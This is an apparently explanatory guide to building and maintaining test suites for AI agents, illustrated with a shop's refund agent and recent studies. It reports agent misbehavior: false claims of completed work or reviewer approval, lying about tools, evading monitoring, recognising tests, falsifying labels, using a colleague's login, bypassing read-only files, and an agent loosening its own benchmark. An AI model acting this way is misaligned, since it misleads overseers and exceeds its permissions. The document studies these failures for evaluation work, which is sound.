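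Lu and colleagues' system, SessionFarmer, accepts longer and messier work:

1. It groups code commits that are at most 24 hours apart and share a conversation. A language model then removes conversations that didn't contribute to the code.
2. It divides each group into episodes with one goal each, keeping an episode only if two separate model calls choose the same start and end.
3. It builds a container that works offline, including any tools that the developer used but the project's files don't list.
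4. It writes a task description from all the conversations, citing the messages behind each requirement.
5. It makes "mutants", copies of the finished code that each break one requirement. The tests must accept the finished code, fail on the starting code and reject every mutant. The model that writes the tests can't see the mutants' code.
6. Another model attempts the task using only the description. If the tests and a review of its solution disagree, the system revises the tests.

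Using all the conversations makes a large difference, because 87.6% of the tasks depend on something the developer said after the first message. For the 34 tasks that spanned several sessions, descriptions based on the first message alone fully covered 26% of the requirements, compared with 75% for descriptions based on all the conversations. However, the agent under test receives a tidier request than the developer wrote. REAP's tasks keep the original wording, but they cover only work that a developer could describe in one message.

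SessionFarmer's tests are still often wrong. Lu and colleagues examined 30 tasks whose tests had changed during refinement, treating GPT-6 Astra's verdicts as correct. For one model's solutions, refinement cut the share of correct solutions that the tests rejected from 68% to 34%, but raised the share of faulty solutions they accepted from 8% to 24%. The shop could use mutants on a small scale, for example by checking that its toaster grader rejects a run in which the agent refuses the refund in its reply but pays it anyway.

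### Checking a suite with models of known strength

Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, describe another system at Meta. It checks whether a whole set of tasks can tell strong models from weak ones:

1. An AI agent writes a database query that selects adopted code changes from one group of teams. The title and summary of each change become the task.
2. Several models attempt the tasks, and a grader model compares their code with the developer's.
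3. The agent checks that models in each stronger tier beat those in weaker tiers by at least five percentage points, and that every pass rate is between 10% and 85%.
4. If a check fails, the agent revises the set and tries again. It changes the query first and the passing score last, and it can't adjust the grader to get the ranking it wants.
5. A person reviews the set before the company accepts it.

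The five resulting sets could also be used to rank models that had not helped build them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

A set of tasks can rank models well and still contain poor tasks. Engineers at Meta reviewed 30 randomly chosen tasks and rated six of them poor. They also judged five of 58 grader verdicts wrong. In all five, the grader had failed an agent for missing details that appeared in the developer's code but not in the task description. The ranking check can't catch this, because an unclear task lowers every model's score.

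A bad grader can also rank models correctly. Shahidi and colleagues tried one that read only the agent's account of its work, not the code. It ranked the models correctly but passed at least 90% of every model's attempts, and only the 85% ceiling revealed the problem. A grader that accepted the kettle agent's closing message as true might seem just as sensible in a comparison of two agents.

In one case, a model got 0% because someone had entered its name incorrectly, but the agent took this for low ability and made the tasks easier to pass. The researchers later withdrew that set of tasks, and they now check that models have run properly before looking at their scores.

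### What the filters remove

Lu and colleagues report how many candidates SessionFarmer lost at each stage when they applied it to a public collection of coding sessions:

| What the filter requires | Before | After | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suitable license, accessible code and a readable transcript | 5,851 sessions | 3,805 sessions | 35% |
| A conversation that contributed to the code | 2,708 groups | 1,315 groups | 51% |
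| A suitable episode that two model calls agree on | 1,367 groups | 339 groups | 75% |
| A reasonable size, few sessions and no duplicates | 356 episodes | 338 episodes | 5% |
| A container that works offline | 338 episodes | 337 episodes | 0.3% |
| An accurate description and acceptable original code | 337 episodes | 275 tasks | 18% |
| Reliable tests | 275 tasks | 242 tasks | 12% |

Multiplying the percentages doesn't give an overall rate, because the system regroups the work between stages and one group can contain several episodes. The biggest loss comes from the search for suitable episodes, which excludes documentation, changes of fewer than 100 or more than 5,000 lines, and work that needs outside accounts or special hardware. Containers are rarely a problem, partly because the system has already removed the work that would be hardest to rebuild.

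Jha and colleagues started with tens of thousands of code changes and kept 132 tasks, roughly 1% or fewer. They filtered out documentation, changes that affected only a program's appearance, test writing and vague requests, but don't report how many changes each filter removed. They also restricted the study to conversations with a single request. They warn that the remaining tasks are probably cleaner and better specified than developers' usual requests.

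Shahidi and colleagues don't report losses by filter either, but they describe a check that changed most of one group's tasks. Two models had scored almost the same on them, so the system rewrote its query to select larger changes and replaced 81 of the 96 tasks. The new set separated the models better but represented the teams' smaller jobs less well. Shi and colleagues deliberately preserved the mix of work. They sorted 14,603 coding sessions by type of task and user, chose 300 that matched the overall mix, and kept 129 after further checks.

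REAP, SessionFarmer and Benchmark Factory all need a finished code change to supply the right answer, so they tend to miss work that a developer abandoned because the agent kept failing. That work may contain the failures most worth testing. The shop can keep such cases because its staff write the right answer themselves, as they did for the toaster. But its own conditions for promotion could also exclude serious failures. If engineers can't rebuild the bank's systems, for example, they may drop every mistaken bank transfer and end up with a suite that covers only small card refunds. The shop should record each run it rejects and why, so that it can see which serious failures have no test.

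## Keeping and reusing the promoted collection

If the shop promotes five runs a week, it will have about 260 cases after a year. Engineers will use them to test new versions of the agent, but they could also use them to check a judge, provide examples in the agent's instructions or train a model. These uses need different kinds of run, and using a case for one purpose can spoil it for another.

| Use | Runs that suit it | What goes wrong if the shop reuses them |
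|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Fixed failures and correct runs with a clear right answer | As training data, they teach the agent the answers to its own tests |
| Capability test | Realistic cases that the agent often fails | In the regression suite, their constant failures hide new ones |
| Checking a judge | Complete runs with human labels, both good and bad | In the judge's instructions, they make the judge look too accurate |
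| Example shown to the agent | Short, correct runs whose outcome someone has checked | As tests, they let the agent copy the answer |
| Training data | Many varied, correct runs, or pairs of better and worse replies | As tests, they reward memory |

Regression tests catch faults that ordinary software tests miss. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes releases of Qwen Code CLI, a coding agent, that passed their functional tests but solved fewer tasks or worked less efficiently. The project had no automated checks of how many tasks the agent solved or how many tokens it used. The researchers call this a plausible explanation for why the faults reached users, though not necessarily the only one.

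A judge check uses the whole recorded run, including the old agent's mistakes, so the kettle recording can test whether a judge notices the false promise, but not whether a new agent would make it.

Training data needs the strictest check of what counts as success. *TrajectoryDB* describes a common method in which a team keeps only successful runs and trains a model to reproduce the agent's messages in them. The kettle and toaster runs both ended with a satisfied customer, so a team that equated satisfaction with success would train its agent to invent refunds and to pay claims it had just refused.

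A failed run can still be useful for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The shop could keep the kettle run up to the tool error, then pair the false promise with a reply that asks for another card. Chen and colleagues propose building pairs in roughly this way from the runs they select with their signals, but they tested only the selection.

### Outages and service limits

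Chen and colleagues argue that some failures, including outages, rate limits and conversations that outgrow the model's maximum length, should never be used as training supervision. These failures don't reflect the quality of the agent's decisions, so a model trained on them can learn spurious correlations. Suppose the shop's payment service goes down for an hour and 300 refund calls fail. If the shop labels those runs as bad examples, the model may learn to avoid the refund tool, even though calling it was correct.

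They still consider these failures useful for diagnosing the system, and separate them from failed actions that do reflect the agent's choices, such as calling an unsuitable tool or repeating the same call.

The argument applies to the failed call, but not necessarily to what the agent did next. If the agent told 40 of those 300 customers that their refund was on its way, it made 40 false claims. The shop could use a few of them in preference pairs and build a regression test in which the refund tool is down.

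### Separating test data from training data

A test can show how the agent handles new cases only if the agent hasn't learned from the cases in the test. Putting each trajectory in either the training set or the test set doesn't ensure this, because several trajectories can come from the same task.

In *Canonical Procedural Actions*, for example, the final test batch had 32 runs, none of which had appeared in the five earlier batches that Li and colleagues used to develop their labels. But these runs covered only 26 tasks, and 16 of those tasks had appeared in the earlier batches through other runs. The researchers call this "trajectory separation, not task separation".

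Larger collections have the same problem. *AgentDrift* (2026) contains 12,536 runs for training detectors of hijacked agents, which follow instructions that an attacker has planted in their data. In its ordinary split, every task template appears in the training, validation and test sets. *DriftNet* (2026) uses a second split of the same data in which the sets share no templates, because a detector could otherwise score well by recognizing the task. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns of failures during a run, ensures that every test task also occurs in training. That suits a team whose agent repeats a fixed set of tasks, but the scores may not hold for new tasks.

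*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) measures how much the split can matter. Zhao tried to predict failures from how the steps in a run depend on one another, and scored the predictions by ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. On one set of coding runs, adding these dependency features raised the score by 0.085 when runs of the same task could fall on both sides of the split, but lowered it by 0.011 when Zhao kept each task on one side. On τ-bench, keeping each task on one side reduced the gain from 0.046 to 0.028.

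The shop should separate its data in three ways:

- **By task.** The toaster test, its paired case and all reworded versions stay on one side.
- **By user.** All of a customer's chats stay together, because the kettle customer's second chat reveals what went wrong in the first. This also keeps the reseller's near-identical requests on one side.
- **By time.** Training runs come from before a chosen date and test runs from after it, since the agent will serve future customers. Jha and colleagues also want test tasks to be newer than the data used to train the models they compare.

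*FocusMem* (2026), a memory system for agents that operate websites, matches tasks by comparing their identifiers, their annotated instances, and their instructions with the details removed. "Refund $48 for my kettle" and "Refund $62 for my toaster" could then count as the same task even if their identifiers differ. The system runs these checks when it builds the training set and again when it retrieves examples, so an agent never receives a record of the task it is trying to solve.

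If the shop applied this rule too broadly, all refund requests would fall on the same side of the split, leaving none for training or none for testing. The shop could use narrower groups, such as refunds that fail because of an expired card.

Software can enforce the split between training and test cases. *EMMA* (2026), a system that learns from past runs, creates its split once and does not run if the data no longer match a stored fingerprint. The export tool in *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026) does not build a training package unless a frozen test set already exists. The shop could assign each case to training or testing when promoting it. A test case can later become training data, but it is then no longer an unseen test for any model trained on it.

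### Versions, duplicates and owners

Every change to the suite needs a new version number. Suppose the agent passes 188 of 200 tests, or 94%, and the shop adds ten tests that the agent fails. The pass rate drops to about 90%, although the agent hasn't changed. To compare two agents, the shop has to run both on the same version of the suite.

Labels need a history too. *TrajectoryDB* proposes storing the evidence, judge model and criterion behind each label, so that a team can find the labels to recheck when one of these changes. For example, if the shop decides that logging in counts as an identity check for refunds under $100, it can look up every run labelled as missing that check.

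If 30 of 200 tests are duplicates involving expired cards, a single fault can move the pass rate by 15 points. The shop can keep a few of these tests and link the rest to them as evidence of how common the fault is. But duplicates should stay in a random sample used to check a judge, because removing them would change the mix of runs and therefore the judge's measured error rates.

Anthropic found that it worked best to have a dedicated team maintain the testing infrastructure while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tasks. It also encourages salespeople and customer-success managers to contribute tasks. At the shop, the customer-service manager could be responsible for the right answer to each refund test, and an engineer for the database copy and the grader. Without a named owner, a test can easily go out of date when the policy behind it changes.

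### Moving solved tests and reading the results

As the agent improves, the capability suite becomes less informative. Anthropic notes that near the top of the scale, large improvements in ability show up as small increases in score. Qodo, a code-review company, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because the company's tests allowed only one attempt at a short task and missed the model's gains on longer work. Qodo then built a new set of tests.

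Solved tests can move to the regression suite, but one successful trial isn't enough evidence that a test is solved. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing company agents, uses pass^k, which counts a case as passed only if it succeeds in all k trials. For safety rules, every case must pass, and for ordinary rules, a chosen share of cases must pass, such as 95%. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

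Moving tests also changes the capability score. If the agent passes 50 of 100 capability tests and 30 of those 50 move, it now passes 20 of the remaining 70. The score falls from 50% to 29% without any change in the agent.

An occasional failure in the regression suite is normal. If the agent passes each of 200 tests 99% of the time, it has a 13% chance of passing them all in one round. Engineers should rerun a failed test several times before they blame the latest update.

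*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) shows how misleading a single round can be. The researchers planted a defect in a simulated airline agent and compared the faulty version with the original on seven tasks. In the first round, the original passed three tasks and the faulty version none, a difference of 43 percentage points. When they ran each task three more times, the original passed 3 of 21 trials and the faulty version again none, which reduced the difference to 14 points.

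Another planted defect improved the agent's results on the 13 tasks it affected, because it removed a rule that the original agent had applied too broadly, refusing too many requests. Such improvements can offset real damage in the overall pass rate. If an update breaks eight of the shop's tests and fixes eight others, the pass rate stays the same, so engineers should also list the tests whose results changed.

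### Retiring tests

Suppose the shop extends its refund period for damaged goods from 30 days to 60. The toaster arrived 41 days before the claim, so the correct answer changes from a refusal to a refund, and the old test would fail a correct agent. To keep testing whether the agent refuses late claims, the owner can move the delivery date back to 71 days before the claim and update the policy and the recorded refusal. If a new refund tool automatically asks for another card, the expired-card test may no longer be needed, and the shop can retire it.

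Coding tests go out of date even without a policy change. Jha and colleagues found that later edits to the code make a growing share of old tasks unusable, so the number of usable tasks in a frozen collection would keep falling.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* takes the opposite approach: it adds regression cases but never removes them. A case joins the permanent set as soon as engineers merge the fix, and the set gets a new version number. This prevents anyone from dropping an inconvenient test. It suits lasting rules, such as never showing one customer's address to another, but not rules the shop can change at any time, such as its refund period.

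The shop can get most of the benefit of both approaches by keeping every record but marking outdated tests as retired, with a date and a reason. Someone other than the engineer whose update failed the test should approve each retirement. A test that has passed for a year may still be useful, though the shop could run it less often.

### Why the pass rate is not a failure rate

Suppose the shop builds 50 tests from 50 failed runs of an agent that fails only 5% of its live runs. If the same agent fails each test 40% of the time when rerun, it will pass about 30 of the 50. The pass rate rises from 0% to 60% without any fix, because the shop chose cases that had happened to go wrong.

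Engineers then work on the remaining failures until the agent passes 49 of the 50 tests, or 98%. If those tests cover the kinds of failure that make up 30% of live failures, and the fixes eliminate all of those failures, the live failure rate drops from 5% to 3.5%. Neither the 60% nor the 98% pass rate shows this drop.

Weighting can't fix this, because the shop promoted runs for their harm, novelty and ease of rebuilding, so each run's chance of being promoted is unknown. The shop still needs the weekly random sample to measure the live rate.

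The fixes may also fit the tests too closely. For example, an engineer could tell the agent to refuse a refund if a customer who has already been refused one asks to cancel the order. The toaster test would pass, but a customer who asked for store credit instead might still get the money.

A similar problem appears when models write code. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) examined 229 code fixes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed model-written tests. Of these, 50 (22%) failed the hidden official tests or broke something that had worked before. Nobody had yet revised the fixes to satisfy the model-written tests, so the failures came from weak fixes, weak tests or both. Newer models may do better, but passing a visible test doesn't prove that a fix works beyond the cases tested.

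To detect fixes that are too narrow, a team can write several versions of each promoted failure and hide some from the engineers fixing the agent. If the agent passes 98% of the visible versions but only 80% of the hidden ones, the fixes are probably too narrow. Once the engineers have studied a hidden version, it counts as visible, and the team needs a new hidden one.

### How SWE-chat changed in five months

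Even a collection that grows steadily can become a poor match for current use. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. Between the April and September 2026 releases, the number of sessions more than tripled, to almost 18,000, and the contents changed:

| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
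|---|---|---|
| Software projects | 205 | 707 |
| Sessions using Claude Code | 85% | 68.8% |
| Agent-written code that developers kept | 44.3% | 59.4% |

The last row doesn't prove that coding agents improved by 15 points, because the later release includes different projects and a different mix of agents, and developers' habits changed. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote nearly all the committed code grew from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Baumann and colleagues point out that developers who work this way may keep more code because they check it less.

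A growing collection also understates recent change, because the old sessions remain in the average. If the September release is three times as large as the April one and still contains all the April sessions, only about 61% of the newer sessions used Claude Code. The shop should compare its suite with the latest month's random sample, not with everything it has recorded. If bank transfers have grown from 1% of its traffic to 6%, the suite may need more of them.

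Even as SWE-chat grows, it can miss sessions in which a developer gave up and discarded the agent's work, because its logs are tied to committed code. About 16% of its sessions still come from one project, run by the company that makes the logging tool.

SWE-chat also shows why separating training and test data matters beyond a single company. Other researchers have turned its sessions into a benchmark, SWE-Together, and Baumann and colleagues suggest that its success ratings could help train models. A team that trained a model with those ratings and tested it on SWE-Together might be using some of the same sessions for both.

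### Running fewer tests

A large suite can be expensive to run. On SWE-bench, a public set of more than 2,000 coding tasks, one full run could cost over $8,000 at a limit of $4 per task. Running only some of the tests after each change would save money but give a less accurate result.

*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* describes a way to choose a subset of tasks. The method groups tasks by how often earlier versions of the agent solved them. It then removes words that reveal the result, such as "passed", from each recorded run and converts the run into an embedding. From each group, it picks the tasks whose embeddings are closest to the group's average. Later versions of the agent attempt only those tasks, and their success rate is used as an estimate for the full set.

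Selecting 10% of the tasks cut the cost of six full runs from 3.44 billion tokens to about 345 million. The researchers measured accuracy on many sets of 250 tasks, so a 10% subset had 25. The table gives the errors, in percentage points, when the model behind the agent changed:

| How the 10% was chosen | Typical error | Largest error, typical draw | Largest error, unlucky draw |
|---|---|---|---|
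| At random | 7.3 | 13.8 | 22.4 |
| At random within groups by past success | 5.0 | 9.6 | 15.9 |
| Closest to the average of each group | 4.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

The last method always picks the same tasks from the same records, so it can't make an unlucky draw. In one extreme case with a 5% subset, random selection within groups drew 12 tasks, all of which the new model solved, giving an estimated success rate of 100% when the true rate was 43%. The trajectory-based method estimated 42%.

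Most of the improvement in typical error comes from grouping tasks by past success, which doesn't require embeddings. With 20% to 30% of the tasks, random selection within those groups was nearly as accurate on average, though it produced larger occasional errors. The researchers recommend choosing the tasks using results from at least three past full runs, or from only the two or three most recent ones if full runs are infrequent. They also recommend choosing again after a major change to the agent.

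Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, use item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, it estimates an agent's chance of solving a task from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

The more detailed version also learns from summaries of past runs. A new agent attempts 10% of the tasks, and the model uses the results to estimate the agent's ability and predict its score on all of them. Across four coding benchmarks, the average error was 4.1 percentage points, and the predicted ranking of agents correlated with the true one at 0.973. The method learned from the runs of many earlier agents, between 14 and 70 per benchmark, and a single company may not have runs from that many.

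Both studies covered only code repair, and an error of about four points is too large to detect a small decline. A subset that estimates the overall success rate well can also miss individual failures. If an update makes the agent fail two of the shop's 200 regression tests, a random 10% subset has only a 19% chance of including either one. Choosing typical tasks could make this worse, because harmful cases are often atypical. The shop should always run its tests for high-harm actions, such as bank transfers, and run the full regression suite before each release.

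## Real deployments compared with synthetic test suites

The shop's promoted tests come from runs with real customers. Engineers can also use a synthetic test suite, which is a set of situations invented by people or language models. They have to do this if the agent has no customers yet.

### The case for each source

Real runs show what customers ask for and how often, and they reveal agent failures that nobody expected. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found severe cases of misrepresenting success and of evading monitoring, each in around 2% of sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work, a failure that an engineer writing tests in advance would have had to think of first.

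But a failure has already affected a customer by the time the shop records it. The worst failures also rarely appear in the records. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The shop would take nearly four years to record that many conversations.

Synthetic tests can run before launch, and they can repeat dangerous situations that are rare in real traffic. Suppose five callers a year try to get a stranger's address from a shop's agent by posing as the stranger's spouse. The shop would see only five attempts a year in real traffic, but it could run a synthetic version 100 times in an afternoon.

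Written tests also let researchers change one detail and hold everything else constant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated cybersecurity exercises that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on the model. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Recorded traffic could hardly isolate the effect of that change, and nobody could responsibly run the experiment on real systems.

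### Where invented tasks and users differ from real ones

Synthetic suites often contain a different mix of work from real use. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) studied 4,782 agent sessions by software engineers using JetBrains programming tools. A language model sorted about 14,000 of the engineers' messages into 16 types. Bug fixes and new features made up 45% of the messages, compared with 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark. The other messages included requests to explain code, plan a change, review work or run a command.

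The benchmark also gives the agent each task in a single detailed message. About half of the real sessions had only one message too, but 33% had at least three, and in those the engineers often switched between types of request.

To test whether this matters, the researchers split each of 700 benchmark tasks into three successive messages and kept the original final tests. Splitting roughly doubled the agents' costs but didn't consistently change how many tasks they solved. A team that relied on the single-message version could therefore underestimate its costs by about half while getting the success rate about right. The evidence on success rates is weak, though, because the researchers ran each condition only three times and did no significance tests.

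They also sorted messages from three public collections of coding sessions, including SWE-chat, and found that each had a different mix. They conclude that no benchmark is realistic for everyone, and that each should name the users it represents. To measure how closely a benchmark matches those users, they propose this score:

score = 100 × (S₁ × S₂ × S₃)^(1/3)

The three values compare session lengths, types of request, and the order in which one type follows another. Each is 1 if the benchmark and the real sessions have the same distribution, and 0 if the distributions don't overlap. If the shop's suite scored 0.9 on length, 0.8 on type and 0.5 on order, its total would be 71. Because the formula multiplies the values, a suite that scores 0 on any of them gets a total of 0.

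The percentages are approximate because the language models used for sorting agreed on only 76.1% of labels, and nobody measured their accuracy against human labels. A close match between a test suite and real traffic isn't always desirable, because a suite with exactly the shop's mix of traffic would contain almost no callers posing as a spouse.

Synthetic test suites also differ from real deployments when they simulate the customers. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who took the customer's role in τ-bench's retail tasks. The agent did worse with simulated customers than with people on hard tasks, and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well, and they exposed different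 failures than people did. A suite that uses only simulated customers could therefore miss that the agent serves some groups badly.

The shop can measure this gap in its own suite. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaces the simulated customer with a person in 165 τ-bench tasks and keeps the agent and the grading the same. The shop's staff could do this for 30 of its tests.

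### Forecasting a release from old conversations

OpenAI has tried to combine the realism of recorded traffic with the timing of a test before launch. Its method, deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
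4. A grader model labels each reply using fixed instructions. The share of replies with a given behavior is the forecast for that behavior.
5. After the release, the researchers apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the results.

Williams and colleagues tested this on the 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations described earlier, which covered four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of behavior: 11 kinds of harmful content and nine others, such as lying about tools. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their final forecasts after its release but before looking at the real rates. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

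The first comparison was between the method and OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover only nine kinds of harmful content. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of such content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%), and the existing tests did so in 7 (54%).

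There were only thirteen cases, and the methods disagreed on only five of them. The simulation was right in all five. If the methods were equally good, one of them would be right in all five about 6% of the time. Three of the five concerned extremist content. The existing tests had found no failures of that kind in any model, so they couldn't predict a direction.

A new forecast is also likely to do worse than 92%, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation predicted the right direction in 20 (74%) and the existing tests did so in 16 (59%).

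### Where the forecasts failed

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from very accurate to badly wrong. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming to have completed work it hadn't | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning indicated was untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
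| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The method did best in the first row, where it predicted that lying about tools would triple. Last period's rate could not have shown that increase. In the last row, the forecast for what the researchers call calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. It would have led OpenAI to expect the behavior to almost disappear, but its rate tripled.

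Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its estimates were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It was closer for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. When a rate changes little, the last period's figure is already close, and the simulation adds errors of its own.

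The average depends heavily on a few common behaviors. Williams and colleagues first recorded the previous rate for untrue statements as 74 instead of 268. With that mistake, the simulation seemed better on average than last period's rates, though not significantly. They also compared the forecasts with rates estimated from the existing tests, and the simulation was closer in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). They don't treat this result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

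To find out where the errors came from, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on its predecessor's. Suppose a behavior has a real rate of 40 per 100,000. If the new model's own conversations give 10 when replayed and the old model's give 8, the error splits as follows:

- environment error: 40/10 = 4, because the replay software differs from the live service
- prefix error: 10/8 = 1.25, because people wrote the replayed messages to a different model
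- total error: 40/8 = 5

With a perfect environment, the biggest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve replay software, even though they can't know what users will write next month. The researchers suspect the environment error came mainly from a difference between the test software and ChatGPT's own, which they have since fixed. They also think drawing conversations only from the most recent weeks might reduce the prefix error.

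The prefix error may not be small for every release, because each new model in the study served much the same purpose as the one before. If the shop's agent becomes able to book repairs, last month's conversations will contain few repair requests, so replaying more of those conversations won't help much.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. It says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and that it complements adversarial testing rather than replacing it.

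The simulation can also help find new kinds of misbehavior. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had been using the method then. The researchers call this limited evidence, because it is one example and the behavior is fairly common.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. If an agent behaves well only because it has noticed the test, the result is a poor guide to how it treats customers. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways:

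| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real ChatGPT traffic | Simulation | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model labels the run a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% | 99–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% | 0% |
| The reasoning considers oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The alignment tests looked for scheming and cheating, and the capability tests included coding tasks and mathematics questions. The first row shows that the model can recognise these tests when asked, and the other two show whether it mentions being tested without being asked. The model recognised tests mostly by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Looking like an exam matters less for a mathematics problem than for a test of honesty, where a model might behave better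 because it expects to be graded.

The simulation may not stay this close to real use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using a language model to simulate the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic.

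The original runs came from several models, so the 0.76% isn't a direct comparison. OpenAI gives more weight to the guessing test described earlier, in which a judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. According to the same system card, Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did. A low rate of visible test awareness is therefore weaker evidence for Astra than for GPT-5.2.

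Outside testers had the same difficulty with synthetic tests. In one invented research task, Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low misbehavior rates were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had only three days to test. Astra did misbehave in the UK institute's simulated exercises, but it often considered that they might not be real, so it might have been more careful on real systems.

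More realistic tests don't always produce different behavior. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which an auditor model invents a situation and tries it on the model under test. They gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. The share of comparisons in which a judge mistook the test for the real interaction rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating didn't change significantly.

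### Continuing real coding sessions

Another approach is to start with a real session and invent only what happens next. Lim and Neo call this a continuation audit. They cut each of 100 public SWE-chat sessions at a natural point. An auditor model then wrote the next few user messages and tool results, steering toward a situation where the agent might go beyond its instructions. They tried three situations with three models, for a total of 900 audits.

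The continuations looked about as realistic as the sessions they came from. A judge comparing them with other real sessions picked the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for Petri scenarios built from scratch. A check of the 900 audits found five in which the agent seemed unsure whether it was in a test, and none in which it stated outright that it was. The same check flagged one of 100 untouched sessions.

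| Situation | What counted as overstepping | Audits with overstepping, by model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's login fails, and a colleague's is nearby | Using the colleague's login | 1–6% |
| The user asks only "how" and "why" questions | Changing files | 6–31% |
| A file the agent needs to edit is read-only | Trying to get around the protection | 87–94% |

The high rates in the last row are partly a matter of interpretation, since an agent could think a file had been made read-only by mistake. Lim and Neo therefore reran those audits with a written rule against editing read-only files. Two of the models stopped editing them completely, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 audits. Both rounds used the same sessions, so the written rule is the most likely reason for the drop.

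These percentages don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the auditor deliberately created temptations. In some audits, the agent never encountered the temptation because it didn't run a command that would have revealed the colleague's login. The realism scores come from only 10 of the 100 sessions. The auditor and judges came from the same model family as one of the tested models, which may have affected that model's results.

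The shop could do the same with its own runs by taking 100 real chats about orders and having a second model continue each one as a caller who wants someone else's address. The start of each chat would be real, including its typing errors, and engineers would have to invent only the dangerous request.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) takes this further by replaying whole sessions with a simulated user, who works from what the original developer wanted, the standards they applied and the conditions for their requests. In a test on recorded sessions, the simulated user's replies were closer to the real users' than those of any other method tested. However, it asks only for what the original developer asked for, even if the new agent's work would have led a real person to want something else. It also reads every tool result, which a busy developer may not do.

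### Public conversations in place of private ones

Most outside researchers can't see OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried their method on WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people in these conversations got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. Three newer models each rewrote the last reply in 100,000 of the conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which one would misbehave less, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

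These are good results for conversations that are two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat even elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although nobody had seen the behavior when the conversations took place.

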